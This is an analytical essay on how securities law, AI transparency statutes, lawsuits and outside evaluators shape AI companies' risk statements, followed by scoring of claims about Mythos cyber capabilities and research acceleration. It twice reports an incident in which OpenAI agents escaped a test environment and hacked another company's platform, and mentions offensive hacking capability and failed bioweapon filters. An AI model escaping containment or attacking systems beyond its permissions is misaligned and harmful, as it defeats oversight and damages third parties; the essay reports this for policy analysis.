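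In 1995 Congress created a "safe harbour" that protects listed companies from private suits over forward-looking statements, meaning predictions and plans, as long as meaningful warnings accompany them. The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, so it did not cover the predictions in Anthropic's S-1.

Court rulings still gave the company some protection. Judges may dismiss a complaint about a prediction if the prospectus accompanied it with specific warnings, which is another reason to include many warnings. In *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so the company can now use the safe harbour for later predictions, which makes a forecast legally less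 risky in December than it was in October.

The warnings did not deter investors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company sold the shares at $83 and that they opened at $111.50. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. These results do not show that the warnings attracted buyers, who could also see how fast the company's revenue was growing. The legal risk also remains, but buyers can sue only if they lose money, so the risk section will matter most if the price falls.

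### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic revised its prospectus several times, and one paragraph shows how both securities law and the company's safety policy affected the same claim. The paragraph concerns the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would reach the threshold if it built a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubled.

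For the doubling to count, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, as opposed to extra staff or chips, and the trend must look likely to bring still greater acceleration. The policy applies if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" such a doubling. Zinner traces what the company told investors about it:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards.
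- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a line saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

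The 2 November edit restated a hypothetical risk as an admitted fact, as a lawyer who had read the Facebook ruling would advise, though the change may simply reflect new information. Zinner found no separate announcement of the 10 November decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Some of the most important news about the company's safety policy that autumn therefore appeared in a document for people buying shares, where omitting it would have been legally risky.

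The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research. But someone who read only the card would have gotten a more reassuring picture.

There is a good argument for acting on an expectation, since precautions come late if a company waits for measurements to show that research has sped up. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a test score. In the filing, Anthropic does not say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

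It is also hard to say whether the company gains or loses by announcing that it has met this threshold. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. The sentence is therefore both a warning and a forecast of growth, like the warnings that critics of the industry complain about. That ambiguity would carry no risk for the company in an interview, but in a prospectus it might face claims from investors if it hid the acceleration or invented one. This may be why Anthropic stated the conclusion firmly and left out the quantities.

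Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to new plans and reports, but not to stopping development. According to Zinner, the policy's plans are to record critical AI-development activity, use AI to watch for threats from insiders ("humans as well as AI systems themselves"), pursue ambitious security research, and systematically test whether models behave as intended. The company is also to report on its progress, subject to outside review. On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

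### What AI laws require, and what they keep private

California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text.

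These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can publish this summary in a system card, a document that used to be voluntary and is now partly required.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control. Biased hiring software and harm to distressed teenagers fall outside this definition, whatever the total harm, so a company can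 meet all its duties under the law without writing about either.

California receives some information about AI risk that the public does not. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary of the incidents, with the data anonymized and aggregated. Developers may also remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, as long as they describe what they removed and why. They must keep the full version for five years, so a prosecutor could later compare it with the published one.

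The part of SB 53 most relevant to hype is its ban on any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages it. As worded, the ban covers invented dangers as well as concealed ones. The law exempts statements made in good faith and with reasonable grounds, so it probably allows an executive to make a frightening forecast that they sincerely believe and have grounds for.

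Some people fear that the ban will make companies say less. In a LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant argued that the risk of breaking it gives companies an incentive not to talk about catastrophe at all in interviews and posts. The law does make it safer for companies to say nothing when they aren't required to speak. But large developers still have to publish their assessments, and any chilling effect did not stop Altman and a senior Anthropic researcher from warning of disaster in September 2026, more than eight months after the law took effect.

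The fines are probably too small to have much effect in either direction. They are capped at $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for them. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so smaller ones are subject to the ban but not the fine. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion, which makes $1 million about eight minutes' revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. The attorney general would have to rely on press reports, tips and suspicion. The law does protect employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger, and those employees may be the main check.

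SB 53 was meant to make companies' commitments firm, but it may also encourage them to commit to less in their safety frameworks. The law requires large developers to cover certain subjects, including thresholds, but lets each developer set its own thresholds. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Since a company can now be fined for breaking its own rules, flexible rules are the safest to write.

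New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Cooley writes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the amended act closely tracks California's law in many respects.

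Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, and it bans false or misleading statements about compliance, with the same good-faith exception, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Developers must also publish a report on each new model that covers, among other things, its intended uses and any restrictions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. As in California, penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

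Both state laws could still be overturned. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress could override one, but Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported in November that Congress had not yet regulated the technology.

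The European Union relies more on private reports to a regulator. Its AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading information in response to a formal request.

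Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing the code of practice that Bengio and other independent experts drew up in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show compliance another way. Signatories with the most capable models send the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each model, normally by the time they release it. They describe the model, their tests and their safeguards in the report, and explain why they think the remaining risk is acceptable.

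The public has no right to read these reports. The code asks signatories to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercially sensitive information. Privacy means a company can be franker with an official than in a document that rivals and plaintiffs will search. But the company also has a reason to make the danger look small, because it has to argue that its model is safe enough to release. How well the system works depends on whether officials press for evidence, which outsiders will find hard to judge.

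### Sued for reassurance and sued for alarm

Laws against deceiving customers are much older than AI, and they punish companies for falsely reassuring customers. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence.

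The eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI concern both harm and the difference between ChatGPT and how the company describes it. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said, "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice". The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). The sums could be large. Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

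OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. A court could test the first claim, which compares OpenAI with its competitors, but the second is a hedge. Consumer law tends to encourage hedges, because judges usually treat vague praise as salesmanship. A company takes little legal risk by saying it cares deeply about safety, but it may have to prove a claim that its chatbot is safe for a 13-year-old. If the states win, companies will probably give fewer plain assurances and longer warnings.

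A month later, on 12 November, four non-profits used the companies' own warnings in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a judge in San Francisco to halt development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would probably end the world, Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs agree with these warnings, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

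Unlike critics who call the warnings a sales pitch, the plaintiffs take the executives at their word and ask why anyone should let them continue. The complaint would be a good example of criti-hype if it relied only on quotations, but it also describes incidents, most importantly one in July when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and hacked into another company's platform.

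The complaint also cites a warning in Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Securities law gave the company strong reason to include that warning, and within two days opponents were using it in another court. Before the filing, The State of AI had predicted something similar, warning that frank risk factors would help "every plaintiff's lawyer, short seller and hostile senator".

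The suit faces serious obstacles. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the suit names five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself) and developing superintelligence. No court had ruled and no defendant had replied when that account appeared on 13 November. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, and a frightening prediction about an activity does not make it illegal. A judge may well be reluctant to stop an entire industry on these grounds.

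Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can change what companies say. Altman's 2015 warnings now appear in a complaint against his company. Lawyers who read it will probably advise executives to give fewer numerical estimates of the chance that AI will end the world. But a company with a prospectus cannot stop discussing the risk, because the omission could mislead investors. Its easiest option is to say that AI "could" cause grave harm, without saying how or how likely it is.

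### What outside assessors may publish

Outside assessors can make a company's account of risk more specific, depending on the terms of their access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

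Companies made these commitments voluntarily. SB 53 requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators were involved, and a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

Under such terms, METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and then said publicly that the published version understated how much research had sped up. An assessor that can say this publicly makes it harder for a company to understate risks. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing some of its evidence, including "forecasts of metrics for future models".

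Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable worry, since telling rivals how to speed up their research would add to the danger. But readers would need the same information to judge the announcement of 10 November, which rested on expectations about future models. Without it, people who bought the shares had to rely on the company's word, with some help from METR.

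The pressures in the table are inferences based on who reads each kind of statement and who can punish the company for it. Companies may not respond to these pressures as expected.

| Instrument | Audience | Penalty | Likely pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, where no law enforces it | Public, staff, other developers | Loss of reputation | Understatement of how close a model is to a threshold |
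| Prospectus under US securities law | Investors | Suits for buyers' losses, without proof of intent | Overstatement in the number of dangers, vagueness about their likelihood |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January 2027 | Public, and state officials for confidential reports | Up to $1 million per violation | Vagueness in frameworks |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Commission's AI Office, with some public summaries | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Understatement, to justify release |
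| State consumer protection law | Customers | Financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards | Vagueness in place of plain assurances |
| Non-profits' suit under California's Unfair Competition Law | Public | An order to stop development, if the suit succeeds | Understatement or silence |
| Outside assessment agreements | Public, through the assessor's reports | Public contradiction | Less understatement, but vagueness about evidence |

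## Risk claims checked against later evidence

If legal and commercial pressures lead companies to overstate some dangers and understate others, later evidence should reveal the errors. But most claims about AI risk can't be checked this way. A reader can score a claim only if it is specific enough for evidence to contradict it, it has a date, and someone other than its author measures the outcome. The claim may then prove overstated, borne out or understated. Until the date has arrived and someone has measured the outcome, it is not yet testable.

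The extinction statement of May 2023 gives no timeframe, so it can't be checked against later evidence. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade does give one, but a single outcome can't show whether 10% was the right number. Weather forecasters who give a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days can check that it rained on about ten of them, but extinction could happen only once.

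Claims about what a model can do are easier to check than claims about what people will do with it. An outside tester can find out fairly quickly whether a model can break into a web browser. Whether criminals then use it to do so also depends on safeguards, software patches, and whether they have an easier way to steal money.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on about eight million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs in passable English. OpenAI released a small version but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared misleading news stories, impersonation of people online, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. Newspapers simplified this to say that the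 program was too dangerous to release.

OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, watching for misuse in between. The delay did not keep the technology from others, because in August two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-size model online, which they had made with about $50,000 worth of computing.

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though its research partners had found reasons for concern about what the model could do. People in a Cornell University survey gave its text a credibility score of nearly 7 out of 10, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. But these were academic studies, and OpenAI had found little sign of propagandists or spammers using the model.

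The warning only half meets the standard, because it named particular harms but gave no date, and OpenAI did much of the monitoring itself. It is still fair to call the warning overstated for that model. From November 2019 anyone could download and run the full GPT-2 without restriction, so OpenAI's caution can't explain why the predicted flood of fake news didn't follow. In OpenAI's defence, it had called its decision to delay the full release an experiment and admitted it was unsure the decision was right, and the nine-month delay did very little harm.

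OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was closer to the truth about the kind of harm than about the model that would cause it. By 2026 Bengio and colleagues counted harm from AI-generated media among the best-evidenced risks of AI, but much more capable systems caused it. Commentators often cite GPT-2 as proof that companies raise false alarms. It is one example, but it is weak evidence about a later, more capable model.

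### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later Anthropic also held a model back, announcing Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without putting it on general sale. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic's central claim was that AI models had become strikingly good at spotting weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them, and that this one "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills".

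That claim was specific and concerned the present, so an outside measurement was enough to check it, but few people were in a position to make one. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted an early reaction from someone who thought it "smells overhyped" because outsiders could not evaluate the model. The speaker accepted some of the results but wanted to know how much human help the model had received and under what conditions it had found the flaws. These were fair questions for any company that evaluates its own product.

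The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) soon answered some of them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. AISI called the model a step up in a field where performance was already rising fast. The simulated networks were vulnerable, however. According to Quinn, who covered the tests for the technology site Digit, the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

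The claim changed as others repeated it. The sentence in Anthropic's announcement was about the model's skill, but Quinn's article treated the company as claiming a "fundamental threat to cybersecurity", which depends on defenders as much as on the model. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reported that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and correctly described it as general-purpose. But a blog post from the security company Airbus Protect (2026) described a class of models "specifically engineered for advanced cybersecurity tasks".

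The error in the blog post matters because Anthropic and its rivals could choose not to build specialised hacking tools, but if hacking skill comes with general improvement, every developer that makes a better model will have to deal with it. The press also covered a containment test that Anthropic had described in its documents.

Policy writers drew strong conclusions quickly. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model, and the trend behind it, as a national security risk requiring urgent action. It also noted that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had marked a notable jump in February, which makes the April advance look less sudden. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours posted an explanatory video within days of the announcement, and critics accused it and the press of giving an exaggerated impression. Its podcast host, Wiblin, set out a defence in *Have Mythos'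 cyber capabilities been overstated?* but still put himself at "50/50" on whether the critics were right.

### What Epoch AI found

Two months later, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The report separates two skills that Anthropic's announcement had combined, both of which an attacker needs. The first is finding a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a program, such as a line of code that lets an outsider corrupt the computer's memory. The second is exploiting it, which means working out the exact input that turns the weakness into a crash or a break-in.

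Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, into a single index and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be much better than GPT-5.5 at exploitation.

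Sceptics had reasonably pointed out that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored about the same. Epoch AI offers two explanations. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, with both models close to the highest possible score, so a gap could show up only on newer and harder benchmarks. On one of the British institute's simulated networks, the April version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it once.

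The index depends partly on Anthropic. The company built one of the benchmarks, in which models attack programs on the Ethereum blockchain, and some of the scores come from its publications. But much of the gain comes from the British institute's networks and two benchmarks based on real flaws, so removing Anthropic's benchmark would probably shrink the gap without closing it.

Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding software flaws, so it counted the flaws that software makers had published. Across 21 notable organisations, the number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. But the increases may be weaker evidence of the model's ability than they appear, because its arrival coincided with a great deal of new funding for the search.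 Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

Some evidence suggests that other tools would have found some of the flaws Anthropic showcased for Mythos Preview. The start-up AISLE reported that even small models that anyone can download could recognise several of them. The best-known test of Mythos Preview on heavily audited code was on curl, a library whose maintainers had already run several AI scanners over it. The model found one low-severity flaw and reported four others that turned out not to be real. The lead maintainer wrote that he saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools.

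Epoch AI takes the curl result to mean that earlier AI tools had already found the flaws there were to find. That is plausible, but curl is well maintained and may have had few flaws left, in which case even a strong tool would find little. Overall, Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws lies mostly in judging which ones are serious and raising fewer false alarms, which saves human reviewers a lot of time.

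Measurements, mostly made outside Anthropic, confirm the company's claim of a jump in exploiting flaws. Its claim of a leap in finding flaws is unresolved, and will remain so until someone compares models on the same budget.

Some commentators thought the whole jump was less remarkable than it looked. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argued that it fit the existing trend after adjusting for elapsed time and the model's size, though he thought the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break in itself. This disagreement is about what caused the jump, and a company repairing its software has to deal with the stronger model either way.

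### The release in June

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for anyone to use, along with Claude Mythos 5. The new generation was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of the runs on one benchmark of end-to-end attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and found that it generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview.

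Critics could argue from this that April's warning was marketing. If the model was too dangerous to sell in April, it is odd that customers could buy something at least as capable nine weeks later. The restriction had also produced two months of free publicity.

Anthropic did not, however, sell the same thing. Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, and the organisations in Project Glasswing had spent the intervening weeks repairing their software. The rise in published flaws in April and May would be expected whether the delay was meant to give defenders a head start or Anthropic was handing out credits to create good publicity, so it doesn't settle the motive. Epoch AI's measurements do show that the danger Anthropic was advertising was partly real.

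The reply depends on the safeguards working, and a case involving biological weapons gives some reason for doubt. Since May 2025 Anthropic had been running classifiers, programs that block a model's answer when it might help somebody build such a weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company disclosed a gap in August 2026. The classifiers had not run on part of its traffic for eleven months, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed. The gap affected contractors' chats and did not involve the cybersecurity filters, but it shows that a safeguard described in a safety document may not be working.

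Anthropic's warning of harm is much harder to check than its claims about the model's abilities. Epoch AI thinks that if these abilities became widely available without restriction, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. No such increase followed the announcement, but Anthropic had not made the abilities widely available. Sceptics reply that OpenAI did release GPT-5.5 without causing a catastrophe. This is a better argument than most, but the April version of Mythos Preview was much stronger than GPT-5.5 at exploitation. The closest thing to confirmation came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into another company's platform. The incident showed what current models can do to a real system, but it was an accident at a developer, not a crime by a customer.

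### Research acceleration at Anthropic

The clearest case of understatement concerns the speed of AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that the company said AI was significantly speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best tests had saturated.

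*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the report with the private version, which METR read. The public claim was that AI had sped up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

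Nothing in the public sentence was false, since the company's central estimate was below two. But it left out the company's own doubt, and a reader who sees "not yet" will assume the estimate was well below two. The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

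In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the same section of Anthropic's first risk report, from February, and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. It criticised a survey of how staff used the models for its small sample and loosely framed questions. Its other objection, which turned out to be a good one, was that the argument missed the possibility that research might speed up a great deal before AI could do all of it.

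METR published its own measurement along with its review of the August report. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, hiring and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

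METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is of how fast the models improved, not how much faster the staff work. The evaluators were not unanimous.

The public part of the evidence is a composite score, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, perhaps because it had a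 slow period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

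METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its conclusions about risk but not the reasons it found most persuasive, which included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow research down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as a way to keep useful details from rivals.

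This case therefore meets only part of the standard's third condition. Someone other than Anthropic did the measuring, but used Anthropic's data, and nobody else can repeat the calculation. METR disclosed two further weaknesses. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also recognised that criticising redactions might cost it future access. Both pressures would tend to make METR more lenient towards Anthropic, which makes its criticism more credible.

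In November, journalists again exaggerated a finding by dropping its qualifications, this time from an independent measurement. In April, retellings had inflated a company's warning about its own model. According to the summary line of an Associated Press story in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The line omits the measurement's range, its restriction to well-specified tasks and its comparison period.

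This case fits poorly with the theory that companies inflate their technology's power. A claim that AI was doubling the pace of research would have impressed investors, and Dario Amodei had publicly warned about this kind of acceleration in September. Yet the risk report erred towards understating it. One possible reason is the commitments attached to the threshold. Another is that the people who write risk reports are careful and choose lower estimates.

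### Was the talk of productivity exaggerated?

Anthropic's statements about how much its staff gain from AI had met with disbelief in the spring, when the company mentioned a fourfold gain in productivity in connection with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings. Taken literally, a fourfold gain would be hard to achieve, since a programmer whose code appears instantly still has to decide what to write.

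By July the doubts had begun to look weaker. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving an opinion that some of his colleagues rejected, put this figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which may not be true of AI-written code.

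In October, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls on the company's chat system that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, did a calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that makes the figure less implausible. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If the two matter equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. She allowed for a range of two to three times.

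Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must get four to nine times as much done. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten because researchers find the easy ideas first and each new one takes more work.

The agreement with the staff's 12 is suggestive, but both numbers are uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, where models improve 1.3 times as fast, the first two steps of the same arithmetic give only about a 2.6-fold gain in labour. A tenfold gain in October also would not show that the fourfold claim was right in April, because the models had improved in between. The April claim is therefore best left unscored. The sceptics' doubts were reasonable, but the range of plausible values has moved towards the company's figure.

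### How the forecasts have fared

Forecasts of capability are easier to score because forecasters usually attach dates to them. The most widely cited trend comes from METR, which reported in March 2025 that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long it takes a person, was doubling about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update, in which the length doubled about every 3.5 months for newer models. If AI can do one-hour tasks today, in a year it would handle tasks of a little over three hours on the old trend and almost eleven hours on the new one. The tasks are all in programming, however, where companies have concentrated their efforts.

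The table sets some other forecasts beside what has happened since.

| Forecast | Later evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Task length doubles every seven months (METR, March 2025) | About every 3.5 months for newer models | Understated |
| AI writes 90% of code within three to six months (Amodei, March 2025) | By August 2026 Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its own products | Unclear, since he did not specify whose code |
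| AI speeds up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Ryan Greenblatt) | About 2 times at Anthropic, with 1.3 possible | Probably understated |
| The pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 | Several months ahead of it, in Mowshowitz's view | Understated so far |
| Office work fully automated within 18 months (Suleyman) | He later said he had meant individual tasks | Revised before its date |
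| AI helps experts develop new biological weapons by late 2026 (Forecasting AI Futures) | Anthropic puts its November model below its second threshold for biological risk | Not yet testable |
| Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 (Benjamin Todd) | None | Not yet testable |

The forecasts by Greenblatt and Todd come from Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The weapons forecast comes from Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*, which also forecast that AI would be able to help novices develop new biological weapons by early 2028. Developers do most of the measuring of biological risk, so an independent assessment may be slow to arrive even after the forecast date.

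Outside forecasters have mostly underestimated recent capabilities. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, says its author "completely failed to anticipate" the jump in April, when Mythos Preview gained about as many points on a general index in two months as earlier models had gained in six. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's findings in November surprised so many people, including METR's own team, which had not expected substantial acceleration. He says he had already made large revisions to his own expectations. He may be right, but people's memories of what they expected are unreliable, as the xenotransplantation interviews showed, so dated predictions are better evidence.

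One reason for the underestimates is that outsiders see only released models, so even a well-reasoned forecast could be too low. In June METR judged Mythos 5 to be a "roughly on-trend" advance. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that there had been a single step up at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models, which METR saw in the autumn, made that view much harder to defend and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

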